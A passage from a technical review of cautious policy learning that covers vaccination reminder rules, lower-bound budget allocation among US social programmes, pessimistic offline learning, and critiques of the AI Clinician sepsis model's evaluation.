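The first two rules differ less than you would expect from their labels. Their estimated gains are about the same, and the value-maximising rule's gain was already about 1.7 standard errors above zero, close to the 1.96 that a two-sided 95% test requires. Spreading about half of the patients over two or three messages reduces the standard error by at most about a sixth, which is enough to make a borderline result significant. The more cautious rule shows the method's effect more clearly, because it passes a much stricter test despite its smaller gain.

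The rules were also tested against an easy comparison to beat, a random mix of 22 messages and no message, which no pharmacy would choose as its policy. The obvious alternative is to send everybody the "waiting for you" texts, as Duckworth and Milkman recommended. Compared with the random mix, that would raise vaccinations over three months by about 2.5% using the reduced estimate of 2.7 points, or by 3.2% without the reduction. The personalised rules' gain of 3.5% has a different cutoff date and a standard error of nearly 2 percentage points, so it is no real evidence that personalising the messages works better than sending everybody the best one.

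### Testing one rule or the whole frontier

The method uses the test patients' characteristics, but not their treatments or outcomes, to calculate the rules. The IPW estimate for any one rule therefore remains unbiased, and a single test has the right error level. Neither guarantee holds if an analyst tests many frontier rules on the same data and adopts one that passes, as with the clinic's twenty rules, although the estimates for neighbouring frontier rules share most of their errors.

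Bastani and colleagues warn about this problem, but their vaccination example has it too. They estimate gains along the whole frontier and describe the two rules in the table partly by the tests those rules passed, so the stated 95% is somewhat too high. A rule that passes at 99% would still pass after a correction for five tests, but one that only just passes at 95% would fail after a correction for two.

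Their solution is to choose a point on the frontier in advance. The analyst picks a target improvement $\lambda$ and a minimum z-score $Z_{\min}$, and the method stops changing the rule when another unit of improvement would add more than

$$\zeta=\frac{2\lambda}{Z_{\min}^2}$$

to the squared standard error. The cost of each extra unit starts at zero and rises to $\zeta$ in such a way that the average cost is at most half of $\zeta$. An improvement of $\lambda$ therefore has a squared standard error of at most $\zeta\lambda/2$, and its expected z-score is at least $Z_{\min}$. Another option would be to test several frontier rules with simultaneous bounds, like those that Cho and colleagues used for the job seekers. *Policy Learning with Confidence* provides valid inference after a choice from a related frontier, which trades value against standard error.

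The formula is reliable only if the estimated means and variances are accurate. In the vaccination study, the forests predicted highly significant gains along the entire frontier, far above what the test data showed. The method is still subject to the winner's curse, so an analyst who sets $\zeta$ from a model's predictions should expect a z-score below the target.

Another set of simulations shows how much depends on the model. Bastani and colleagues created five hidden types of people and 25 treatments. Each treatment had a 10% chance of being good for a given type and a 10% chance of being bad for it. Their method found significant improvements more consistently than two common alternatives when there were few training records or the types were hard to recognise. But with poor models, rules further along the frontier quickly lost significance, probably because they had started to eliminate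 good treatments. A third alternative, Norm-POEM, which penalises variable estimates, was erratic but sometimes did well. Both Norm-POEM and the researchers' own method had some help in the comparison, because the researchers used Norm-POEM's best results from 20 settings and chose their own method's target after looking at earlier results from the same simulation.

### Refugees with something to gain, or nothing

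The same paper also tests the method on simulated refugees, where a rule cannot exceed each location's capacity. The refugees resemble those in the 2018 placement study, and about 32% find work. Bastani and colleagues trained forests on 24,327 of them and tested the resulting rules on 9,455 others. Each location could take up to a quarter more refugees than it had received, on average over the random assignments.

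They varied how much a refugee's chance of employment depends on the match between person and place. The first column of the table gives the standard deviation of one refugee's chances across locations.

| Variation across locations | Value-maximising rule | Frontier rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | No real gain possible | None significant |
| Small, 3.7 points | Not significant | Similar gains, significant at up to 99% |
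| Medium, 7.4 points | Barely significant at 95% | Similar gains, significant at 99% |

The forests predicted very large employment gains in all three cases, including the one where placement could not help. The frontier rules showed no significant gain in that case, which is reassuring. But each case uses only one simulated data set, and a useless rule would fail a single 5% test 95% of the time. The other two cases are better evidence for the method, because it found significant gains there without giving up much of the improvement.

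### Pooling similar treatments

Merging treatments that appear to work equally well is another way to gain statistical power. Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2021) did this in *Selecting the Most Effective Nudge*, using a randomised experiment on childhood immunisation in Haryana, India. The experiment combined small incentives for parents, text reminders and local "ambassadors" who spread information. The different versions of each produced 75 combinations across 915 villages, or only about 12 villages per combination.

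Treatment variant aggregation rewrites each combination's effect as a sum of steps, such as the extra effect of sending reminders to 66% of parents instead of 33%. It then uses a version of LASSO to find which steps have no effect. The method pools combinations that differ only by those steps and drops combinations that work no better than doing nothing. It never pools a combination that includes incentives with one that doesn't. Finally, it estimates the effects of the remaining groups and corrects the best estimate for the winner's curse.

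With fewer candidates, the winner is less likely to have come first by luck. Pooling also removes near-ties, which would otherwise require a large correction. The best group combined reminders, incentives that rose with each vaccination, and ambassadors whom villagers had nominated as good at spreading information. It increased immunisations by 44%. The same combination without incentives gave the best value for money, with 9.1% more immunisations per dollar than the existing programme.

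Pooling relies on the strong assumption that each step has either no effect or an effect large enough to detect. If an extra reminder helps only slightly, the method may wrongly treat the versions with and without it as equal. Banerjee and colleagues relax this assumption in several ways in simulations and report that the method still performs well.

Bastani and colleagues point out that pooling treatments is equivalent to picking one of the pooled treatments at random, with equal probabilities. Frontier rules also randomise, but they can use unequal probabilities that differ from person to person, and they usually keep more treatments as options. Pooling is therefore less flexible, and Bastani and colleagues consider it ad hoc.

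But pooling makes it easier to stop randomising. A pharmacy that adopted a frontier rule would have to keep sending some patients messages it expected to work less well, because the test applies only to the randomised rule. That matters little for text messages, and the new records would help with the next search, but continued randomisation would be hard to justify for a serious medical treatment. After pooling, the officials in Haryana could choose the cheapest version in the winning group, with low incentives and reminders to a third of parents. The experiment supports that choice only if the pooled versions are equally effective.

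## Dividing a budget among social programmes: maximising a lower bound on welfare

The rules for flu reminders came from records of individual patients, but a government comparing whole programmes often has only a published estimate and a standard error for each. Chernozhukov and colleagues consider an agency with a little extra money to divide among American social programmes. They measure each programme by its marginal value of public funds, which is the benefit to recipients per dollar of net cost to the government. A value of 1.5 means $1.50 of benefit for each dollar.

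The estimates come from the Policy Impacts Library, a public database that the economists Nathaniel Hendren and Ben Sprung-Keyser compiled. Of its 172 programmes, Chernozhukov and colleagues kept the 14 American ones that had estimates based on a randomised experiment and a finite standard error. They treat the eight programmes for people over 25 and the six for younger people as two separate problems, since an agency might not value a dollar equally for recipients of every age.

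EWM allocates the whole adult budget to the programme with the highest estimate, 1.39, a scheme of wrap-around services that help people into work. The standard error of that estimate is 1.11, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.8 to 3.6. A job training programme has nearly the same estimate, 1.38, with a standard error of 0.40. Medicaid (public health insurance) for single adults has a lower estimate, 1.16, but a standard error of only 0.04.

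### Why the bound holds for the winner

Let $\pi$ be a list of budget shares that add up to one, $\hat V(\pi)$ the estimated benefit per dollar of that allocation, and $s(\pi)$ its standard error. Chernozhukov and colleagues choose

$$\hat\pi\in\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\bigl\{\hat V(\pi)-k\,s(\pi)\bigr\}.$$

They call the rule PoLeCe, for "policy learning with confidence", when $k$ is large enough for the lower bounds on all permitted allocations to hold at once. They find $k$ by simulating the largest error, measured in standard errors, across all permitted allocations. Cho and colleagues used the same approach for a short list of cutoffs.

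The proof that the winner's bound is valid takes three steps:

1. With probability of about 95%, no allocation's estimate is more than $k$ standard errors too high.
2. When that is so, $V(\pi)\ge\hat V(\pi)-k\,s(\pi)$ for every allocation $\pi$.
3. The chosen allocation is one of them, so its true value is at least its own lower bound, whatever made the agency choose it.

The data can influence which allocation is chosen, but any allocation that could be chosen is already in the set that step 2 covers. The agency therefore doesn't need separate data for choosing and testing, which it could not get from published estimates anyway. The 95% is approximate because it relies on the estimates being close to normally distributed.

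If two options have independent estimates of 10 and 9, with standard errors of 5 and 1, EWM picks the first. For two independent options $k$ is about 1.95, so the lower bounds are about 0.2 and 7.0, and the rule that maximises the lower bound picks the second. The agency can then report with 95% confidence that its choice is worth at least 7.0.

If the agency may also split its money between the two, the bounds must cover more allocations, so $k$ rises to 2.06. The rule then puts about 6% of the money into the uncertain option. When the errors are independent, a small share adds little to the overall standard error, because the variance depends on the square of each share. But the best bound is still about 7.0, because the larger $k$ offsets the gain from splitting.

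With independent estimates and no limits on the shares, the largest error over all allocations is the square root of the sum of the squares of the programmes' positive errors, each first divided by its standard error. So $k$ depends on the number of programmes but not on the precision of their estimates. The published bounds imply a $k$ of about 3.1 for the eight adult programmes and 2.8 for the six youth programmes. Using the same data twice therefore requires a much larger margin than testing one candidate on four fifths of the records, as Thomas and colleagues did, which requires 1.84 full-sample standard errors.

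### What the rule funds

| Programme | Estimate | Standard error | EWM share | PoLeCe share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Over 25** | | | | |
| Wrap-around employment services | 1.39 | 1.11 | 100% | 0 |
| Job training (JTPA), adults | 1.38 | 0.40 | 0 | 3% |
| Medicaid for single adults, Oregon | 1.16 | 0.04 | 0 | 97% |
| Paycheck Plus (tax credit) | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Work Advance | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |
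| Housing vouchers, Chicago | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Income maintenance, Seattle and Denver | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Padua Pilot | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| **25 and under** | | | | |
| Head Start (preschool) | 1.84 | 0.47 | 100% | 52% |
| Wisconsin Scholar Grant (college aid) | 1.43 | 0.38 | 0 | 48% |
| Year Up | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| JobStart | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| Job Corps | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
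| Job training (JTPA), youth | −0.23 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |

For adults, the estimated benefit per dollar falls from 1.39 under EWM to 1.17 under PoLeCe, while the lower bound rises from −2.06 to 1.04. For young people, the estimate falls from 1.84 to 1.64 and the bound rises from 0.51 to 0.78.

Being able to split the budget helps only the younger group, and for adults it slightly reduces the lower bound the agency can guarantee. If the agency had to fund a single programme, $k$ would be about 2.5 for eight programmes and 2.4 for six. The best bounds would be about 1.06 for adults, with everything going to Medicaid, and 0.72 for young people, with everything going to Head Start.

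Imprecisely measured youth programmes get large shares of the budget mainly because the precisely measured ones have poor returns. Chernozhukov and colleagues attribute these shares to the smaller $k$ used for youth, which makes the rule penalise uncertainty less. That can't be the main reason, because even with the adult $k$ of 3.1 the rule would give nothing to Year Up, the most precisely measured youth programme.

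It is debatable whether an agency should want a penalty as large as $k=3.1$, which comes from the wish to report a guaranteed minimum. Among single adult programmes, job training overtakes the wrap-around services once $k$ exceeds about 0.01, and Medicaid overtakes job training at about 0.6. An agency therefore needs almost no caution to avoid the EWM choice and only moderate caution to choose Medicaid. Chernozhukov and colleagues show that any risk-averse agency with normally distributed beliefs centred on the estimates will maximise $\hat V-k\,s$ for some positive $k$ that depends on its own preferences. An agency that cares only about the expected benefit would use $k=0$.

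The guarantee also covers only sampling error. Chernozhukov and colleagues take the original calculations as given, but note that other assumptions about lifetime earnings, or about the value of free preschool to parents, have produced higher estimates for early education. They infer the standard errors from the database's upper and lower limits. In doing so, they assume that these limits form 95% intervals and that the errors of different programmes are independent. If several studies used the same faulty earnings forecast, their errors would be positively correlated and $s(\pi)$ would be too small for a mixed allocation.

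### How far the choice can be from the best one

The lower bound also limits regret. Let $\pi^*$ be an allocation with the highest true value. The rule's winning bound is at least as high as the bound for $\pi^*$, so regret can't exceed $k\,s(\pi^*)$ plus the amount by which the data underestimate $\pi^*$. If several allocations tie for the highest true value, the argument works for each of them, and the one with the smallest standard error gives the tightest limit. In large samples, with probability of at least about $1-\delta-\beta$,

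$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)\le s_{\min}\,(q+k),$$

where $s_{\min}$ is that smallest standard error and $q$ is the $1-\beta$ quantile of the largest error among the best allocations. With a single best allocation and $\beta=5\%$, $q$ is 1.645.

For EWM, the corresponding limit is $s_{\min}q+s_{\max}k$, where $s_{\max}$ is the largest standard error of any permitted allocation. The limit includes $s_{\max}k$ because an imprecisely measured option can have the highest estimate by chance, however low its true welfare. In the two-option example, if the precisely measured option is better, the limit on regret is 3.6 for the lower-bound rule and 11.4 for EWM, each with 90% probability. If the other option is better, both limits are 18.

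These are upper limits, and they don't show how much regret the penalty can add. Suppose the uncertain option is better by 5. EWM picks it 84% of the time, for an average regret of 0.8. The lower-bound rule picks it only when its estimate is at least 7.8 higher than the precise option's, which happens 29% of the time, so the rule's average regret is about 3.6. The rule does well when the good options are also the precisely measured ones. If the precise option is better by 5 instead, the rule's average regret is 0.03, compared with 0.8 for EWM.

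Chernozhukov and colleagues ran simulations that treated estimates from real experiments as the truth. In one, based on the immunisation experiment in Haryana, EWM's regret averaged 7.9% of the best achievable number of measles shots, slightly less than PoLeCe's 8.8%. But in the worst 5% of simulations, EWM's regret was at least 32%, compared with 13% for PoLeCe. When the outcome was shots per dollar, PoLeCe also had the lower average regret, at 1.0% against EWM's 1.7%.

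### A high bound is not an improvement

A lower bound on welfare does not show that the chosen option beats the current one. Chernozhukov and colleagues also apply PoLeCe to a Kenyan experiment in which savings groups offered members different ways to save for health products. A rule assigns one of four savings schemes or the control condition to each of four kinds of people, defined by sex and marital status, so there are 625 possible rules. EWM's rule has an estimated value of 890 shillings of health spending per person and a lower bound of 100, while PoLeCe's has an estimate of 587 and a bound of 366. PoLeCe's bound is above the control condition's estimated value of 299, but the control condition's true value could be well above that estimate.

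To certify an improvement over a baseline $\pi_0$, the agency should apply the same procedure to differences:

$$\hat\Delta(\pi)=\hat V(\pi)-\hat V(\pi_0),\qquad \hat\pi\in\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\bigl\{\hat\Delta(\pi)-k_\Delta\,s_\Delta(\pi)\bigr\}.$$

Here $s_\Delta(\pi)$ is the standard error of the difference, and $k_\Delta$ is computed from simulated errors in the differences. The baseline scores zero, so the agency keeps it unless another allocation has a positive bound. The chance of a false adoption is at most about $\delta$, by the three steps above. Chernozhukov and colleagues give the formula for differences from a control treatment, but in their applications they maximise the bound on the level of welfare.

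The distinction can change the decision. Suppose the agency now spends its whole adult budget on Paycheck Plus, a tax credit for adults without dependants. PoLeCe's allocation has a lower bound of 1.04, which is above the estimate of 1.00 for Paycheck Plus. But the estimated improvement from switching to that allocation is 0.17 with a standard error of 0.10, most of which comes from uncertainty about Paycheck Plus. No allocation has an estimated improvement of more than about 1.75 standard errors, and a test that covers all allocations requires well over 2. An agency that wanted a guaranteed improvement would therefore keep Paycheck Plus, while one that wanted the highest guaranteed level would move nearly everything to Medicaid.

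### Variance penalties and pessimism

Computer scientists were already penalising uncertain estimates when they learned rules from website logs. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, choose the rule that minimises

$$\hat R_M(\pi)+\lambda\sqrt{\frac{\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\pi)}{n}}.$$

The first term is the IPW estimate of the average loss, with weights capped at $M$. The second is $\lambda$ times the estimate's standard error.

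The losses have to lie between −1 and 0. If they were positive, a rule that never made any of the recorded choices would have an estimated loss and variance of zero, so it would look perfect. With losses of zero or less, that rule gets the worst possible score, and cutting the large weights can only make a rule look worse than it is.

Swaminathan and Joachims prove an upper bound on the loss that holds for all rules at once, and their penalty has the same form. But they choose $\lambda$ by checking performance on held-out records, so the score is no longer a bound at a stated error level. They tested their algorithm, POEM, on four datasets in which each item can have several labels. A weak classifier assigned the labels, and the logs recorded only how many were wrong. In the main version of the algorithm, the penalty reduced the number of wrong labels on all four datasets, by 2% to 25%. *Safe,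 Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that computing the variance requires a pass through all the data, which is slow for large logs, and describes a later method that estimates the penalty from random samples.

In offline reinforcement learning, which learns sequences of decisions from past records, maximising a lower bound is called "pessimism". *Policy learning "without" overlap* (Jin, Ren and colleagues, 2022) applies pessimism to treatment rules and shows that it weakens the overlap assumption. Suppose a hospital gives each of two common drugs to about half of its patients and a third drug to one in a thousand. Kitagawa and Tetenov's bound on EWM's regret depends on the smallest propensity, 1/1000, even if the third drug is useless. EWM needs accurate estimates for all rules, because chance error could give a poor rule the highest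 estimate. A pessimistic method heavily penalises rules that use the rare drug, so it needs an accurate estimate only for the best rule.

For outcomes between 0 and 1, Jin and colleagues' main result is that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)\le 2\beta\,S(\pi^*),\qquad \beta=10\sqrt{2\bigl(v\ln(nK^2)+\ln(16/\delta)\bigr)}.$$

In this formula, $\beta$ is the size of the penalty, $K$ is the number of treatments, and $v$ measures the flexibility of the class of rules (the VC-dimension when there are two treatments). $S(\pi)$ takes the place of the standard error, and Jin and colleagues compute it from the propensities and the treatments people received. If the treatments assigned by the best rule always had a propensity of at least $C$, regret shrinks roughly like $\sqrt{v/(Cn)}$, however rare the other treatments were. No method can improve on this rate in the worst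 case by more than logarithmic factors.

The bound holds at every sample size, but its constants make it useless for most real trials. With 10,000 people, two equally likely treatments, a straight-line cutoff on two characteristics and a 5% error level, the bound on regret is 2.5, but regret can't exceed 1. Limiting regret to 0.1 would take nearly ten million people. In their experiments, Jin and colleagues use much smaller penalties and suggest choosing them by cross-validation, which gives up the guarantee.

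In the simulations, pessimism helped most when the records contained many examples of the best treatment and few of the others. When all treatments were equally common, the two approaches performed about the same. When the best treatments were rare, both did badly. When overlap was patchy, a large penalty could make pessimism perform worse than EWM.

The same theory limits how much worse than a baseline the chosen rule can be. If the baseline is among the candidates, the loss is at most $2\beta\,S(\pi_0)$, which is small when the records cover the baseline well. This guarantee is weaker than safe policy improvement because it still allows a small loss. The method also requires known propensities. Jin and colleagues expect that extending it to estimated propensities will be difficult, because the records contain few examples from which to estimate a very small propensity.

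### Correcting the report instead of the choice

An agency could also keep the EWM choice and use the methods of Andrews and colleagues to report its value more honestly. Their conditional intervals are valid given which option won, and their accompanying estimates are equally likely to be too high or too low. If the intervals only need to be valid on average over the options that might have won, a hybrid procedure performs better. It combines the conditional intervals with projection intervals, which rely on bounds that hold for all the options at once.

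With such a correction, the agency would learn how little it knows about the wrap-around services, but it would still spend the whole adult budget on them. With PoLeCe, it would move the money to programmes for which it can guarantee a larger benefit. Correcting the report makes more sense when the agency has already made its choice, or when it wants the highest expected benefit and only needs an accurate forecast of it.

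Ponomarev and Semenova (2024), in *On the Lower Confidence Band for the Optimal Welfare in Policy Learning*, study how much the best possible rule could achieve. A firm might want to know this before it pays to develop a rule. Since no rule is better than the best one, a valid lower bound for any rule is also a valid lower bound for the best. For example, the bound of 1.04 from an allocation that is nearly all Medicaid shows that the best allocation is worth at least 1.04, even if job training is the best adult programme.

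The most informative bound can therefore come from a rule that isn't the best. In one example from Ponomarev and Semenova, a treatment slightly harms one of two groups, but outcomes vary much less with treatment than without it. Treating everyone is slightly worse than treating only the group that benefits, but its value is so much easier to estimate that it gives a higher lower bound. Ponomarev and Semenova prove that this advantage can remain important in large samples only when many people have treatment effects close to zero.

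They illustrate this with the same job training experiment that Kitagawa and Tetenov used. The table shows 95% lower bounds on the best achievable gain in earnings over 30 months.

| Rules used for the bound | Lower bound per person |
|---|---|
| Train everyone | $718 |
| Random forest on education and earlier earnings, tested on held-out data | $348 |
| Three cutoffs on years of education (11, 15, 18) | $783 |
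| All twelve cutoffs from 7 to 18 years | $650 |
| All twelve cutoffs, ignoring clearly poor ones when setting the threshold | $724 |

Personalising the rule with a random forest halved the bound, because fitting the forest used up data and barely improved the rule. The three education cutoffs did better than training everyone, but adding nine more required extra caution that outweighed the gain. Ponomarev and Semenova chose the three cutoffs because they expected effects to change at graduation. Choosing them after seeing the results would have made the bound invalid.

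The $783 and $650 bounds come from the same formula as PoLeCe, so they also hold for the rule that attains them. The $724 bound applies only to the best achievable gain. The $783 bound is probably for the rule that trains everyone with up to 15 years of education, which has the highest estimated gain, $1,440. That rule trains 96% of people, so at the $774 per trainee that Kitagawa and Tetenov used, it would cost about $742 per person in the population, only about $40 less than the bound.

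## Sepsis in intensive care: sequences of treatment and thin data

The data on flu reminders and the estimates for the social programmes came from randomised experiments. In a hospital, doctors choose each treatment and change it as the patient gets better or worse. Learning a rule from records of this care is harder because the doctors had reasons for their choices and each patient's care involves many decisions in a row.

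Sepsis is a severe infection that causes life-threatening organ failure. Doctors support the patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give and when. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes the AI Clinician, a well-known system that recommends a dose of each every four hours.

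### From hospital records to a dosing rule

They used 17,083 intensive care admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston teaching hospital. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps and described each step by 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm then grouped steps with similar measurements into 750 states. Five dose levels for fluids and five for vasopressors made 25 possible treatments.

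Next they counted how often patients in each state moved to each other state after each treatment, leaving out transitions seen fewer than five times. A patient who survived for 90 days scored 100, and one who died scored −100. The estimated value of giving treatment $a$ in state $s$ is

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\hat T(s'\mid s,a)\bigl[R(s')+\gamma V(s')\bigr].$$

Here $\hat T$ is the estimated probability of moving to state $s'$, $R$ is the score for reaching $s'$ (zero until the patient's record ends), and $V(s')$ is the value of following the rule from $s'$. The discount factor $\gamma$, set at 0.99, makes later outcomes count slightly less. The policy iteration algorithm picks the treatment with the highest $Q$ in every state, recalculates the values under the new rule, and repeats until the rule stops changing.

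Komorowski and colleagues did this 500 times, each time with a different random 80% of the admissions. They evaluated each rule on the other 20%, or 3,417 admissions, by multiplying weights across steps as Thomas and colleagues did for advertisements. Nobody had recorded the doctors' propensities, so the researchers had to estimate them. They also softened each rule for the evaluation, so that it gave the recommended treatment 99% of the time and some other treatment 1% of the time. Otherwise a patient's weight would have dropped to zero the first time the doctor departed from the rule's recommendation.

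They used a bootstrap to compute a 95% lower bound on each rule's value and selected the rule with the highest bound, which was above the 95% upper bound on the value of the doctors' own decisions. They then tested the selected rule on a second database, eRI, with 79,073 admissions to 128 intensive care units across the United States. Its median estimated value there was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. The rule recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% for the doctors.

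### An estimate with almost no deaths

Without discounting, a value of 84.5 would mean that about 8% of patients died, about half the 16.4% of eRI patients who actually died in hospital. According to the 2018 paper, attempts to reduce deaths from sepsis with new treatments had failed for a decade or more. Halving the death rate by adjusting two existing treatments would therefore be extraordinary.

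Accounting for discounting lowers the implied death rate further. By the paper's formula, a surviving patient with a full 72 hours of records (18 steps) contributes 100 × 0.99¹⁷, or 84.3. The middle half of the bootstrap estimates for the AI Clinician ran from 84.3 to 87.7. This may be a coincidence, but it is the range to expect if nearly all the weight had fallen on patients who survived.

A bootstrap cannot detect this problem. If the few patients who carry the weight all survived, resampling will never produce a death among them, and the lower bound will be high whatever the true risk. Komorowski and colleagues considered the bootstrap safe enough for healthcare, though Thomas and colleagues had called it only "semi-safe".

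### How few patients count

The effective sample size shows how many equally weighted patients would carry about as much information as the weighted ones. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, use the standard formula, where $w_i$ is patient $i$'s weight:

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Suppose doctors treat 3,417 patients in ten steps, choosing a high or a low dose with equal probability at each step. A new rule gives the high dose 80% of the time. Each high dose multiplies a patient's weight in the estimate by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and each low dose multiplies it by 0.4. The average squared factor is (1.6² + 0.4²)/2 = 1.36. One step therefore divides the effective sample size by about 1.36, and ten independent steps divide it by 1.36¹⁰, or about 22.

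| New rule's chance of giving the high dose | Effective sample size after one step | After ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (same as the doctors) | 3,417 | 3,417 |
| 60% | 3,286 | 2,308 |
| 80% | 2,513 | 158 |
| 99% | 1,743 | 4 |
| 100% | 1,709 | 3 |

Lowering a rule's probability of giving the high dose from 100% to 99% hardly helps. Only about three of the 3,417 patients would have received the high dose all ten times, and those three would still have about 90% of the total weight under the 99% rule.

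In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) counted how many sepsis patients in MIMIC-III had been treated exactly as a learned rule recommended. Like the AI Clinician, their model used 750 states and 25 treatments. Three of the AI Clinician's developers co-wrote the paper, which came out five months before the AI Clinician paper. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had been treated as the rule recommended. Even a rule that always chose the doctors' most common treatment for each state matched the treatment of only 167.

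Even if none of the 25 had died, the data would rule out only a death rate above 11%. The result would also apply only to patients like them, whose stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Patients with short stays were more likely to be among the 25 because there were fewer chances for their treatment to differ from the rule's recommendation.

### A rule that never treats anyone

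When Gottesman and colleagues used a common weighted estimator to compare several rules, giving no fluids or vasopressors appeared best. Only patients who had received neither could match that rule, and the patients doctors leave untreated are mostly less ill.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis?*, point out that in most of the 2018 paper's 500 models, giving no drugs also had a higher estimated value than the doctors' treatment. They argue that the evaluation does not properly test a rule on the hard cases. When a very ill patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the doctors, but that patient gets almost no weight in the evaluation of a rule that would have chosen a different treatment.

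In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) agree that the estimate for the no-drug rule reflects only the healthiest patients. They say this can't explain their own result, because the AI Clinician uses more vasopressors than the doctors did. But a rule can recommend plenty of drugs and still match the treatment actually given mainly for patients with short stays or good prospects. To settle the matter, one would need to see which patients had the most weight in the estimate.

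The reply also reports that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment. This is reassuring about any single decision, but much less so about a sequence of ten decisions.

Jeter and colleagues also built their own version of the system, using data from 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. They describe one patient for whom it recommended no treatment during hours of dangerously low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues object that this was a different model trained on different patients, and that one patient proves little. They are right, and they had always said that the AI Clinician needed trials before anyone used it. In their reply, they call it a proof of concept that is "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

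### Choosing the best of 500 models

Picking the highest of 500 lower bounds would be risky even with plenty of patients, for the same reason that testing the clinic's twenty rules separately is risky. If the errors were independent, each bound would need a margin of 3.7 standard errors, instead of 1.645, for all 500 to hold with 95% probability.

The real errors were not independent, because the 500 test sets shared many patients. But the rules may have differed a lot. Gottesman and colleagues learned a rule using 100 states, then repeated the clustering from different random starting points. The new rules agreed with the first one on only 26% of treatment choices.

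Selection can also favour models that misestimate the doctors' propensities by chance, which is an example of the winner's curse. Komorowski and colleagues took one rule and estimated the doctors' propensities in 500 ways. The rule's lower bound was above the doctors' upper bound in only 66.4% of these estimates. They add that their selection step discards models in which the estimated propensities lead to a low value.

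The test on the second database largely deals with this problem, because the eRI patients played no part in the selection. It doesn't address the small number of matching patients or the information missing from the records.

### What the doctors could see

A doctor at the bedside can see how a patient looks and how quickly they respond to the first litre of fluid. If these signs go unrecorded, they cause hidden confounding. Doctors give larger doses to patients who look worse, which often makes large doses appear more harmful than they are. Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned rules tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm selected minimal treatment, which doctors had rarely tried.

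Reducing each patient to one of 750 states also discards information that the hospital recorded. In an example from Jeter and colleagues, a patient's blood pressure collapses and a doctor restores it with a vasopressor, all within one four-hour step. The summary for that step could show normal blood pressure and a vasopressor. From this, the algorithm might learn to give vasopressors to people who don't need them. Komorowski and colleagues accept that four-hour steps are coarse and call them a compromise with the available data.

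The 2018 paper also presented evidence that did not use weights. Deaths were least common among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones, and became more common as the gap grew in either direction. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same kind of graph for their own learned rule, for a rule that picked doses at random and for one that never treated anyone, and got the same U shape each time. Most recommended doses are small, so a large gap usually means that the patient received a large dose, and patients given large doses were sicker to begin with. The AI Clinician's graph also averages the gap over a patient's stay, so someone who got a litre more than recommended and later a litre less counts as a perfect match. Its developers acknowledge this weakness in their reply.

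### Later evaluations

Sun and Tang's study shows that analysts who insist on a reasonable effective sample size may have to accept a lower estimated value. The study used 18,377 stays from MIMIC-III and scored survival as 100 and death as 0. On this scale, the doctors' treatment had a value of 94.1. The candidate rules with the smallest effective sample sizes had estimated values close to 100, and the estimates fell as the effective sample size rose. One rule had an estimated value of 96.9 on the test records, with an effective sample size of 2.2.

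They therefore set a minimum effective sample size when selecting rules. With four-hour steps throughout, the selected rule had an estimated value of 94.9 and an effective sample size of 162. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 92.5 to 96.7, so the data do not show that it is better than the doctors. Shorter steps would address Jeter and colleagues' objection but leave even fewer usable patients, because they add decisions to each stay. The effective sample size in the validation records was at most about 80 with one-hour steps but could exceed 350 with eight-hour steps.

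Other researchers have examined how the AI Clinician might work in practice. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four clinical hazards as part of a safety assessment. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an experiment on doctors' prescribing that used the system's recommendations for 24 patient scenarios. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, doctors assessed six simulated patients and received safe or unsafe AI advice. None of these studies measured outcomes for real patients whose doctors followed such a system. *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, a review from September 2026, reports that most AI models for intensive care are still in development or validation.

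In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied the narrower question of when to add a second vasopressor, vasopressin, for patients in septic shock who are already receiving norepinephrine. They used the records of 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals, with 3,608 patients for training and the rest for validation, according to a 2025 summary of the same title by the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine (ESICM).

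Lesnick, who reviewed the study for other clinicians, reports that the model recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. The model also started it earlier, at a median of four hours after the onset of shock, compared with five for doctors. Patients whose treatment agreed with the model had lower odds of dying in hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). *Artificial intelligence in health care* puts the hospital death rate in septic shock at over 40%. If 40% of the other patients died, an odds ratio of 0.81 would mean that about 35% of the patients whose treatment agreed with the model died.

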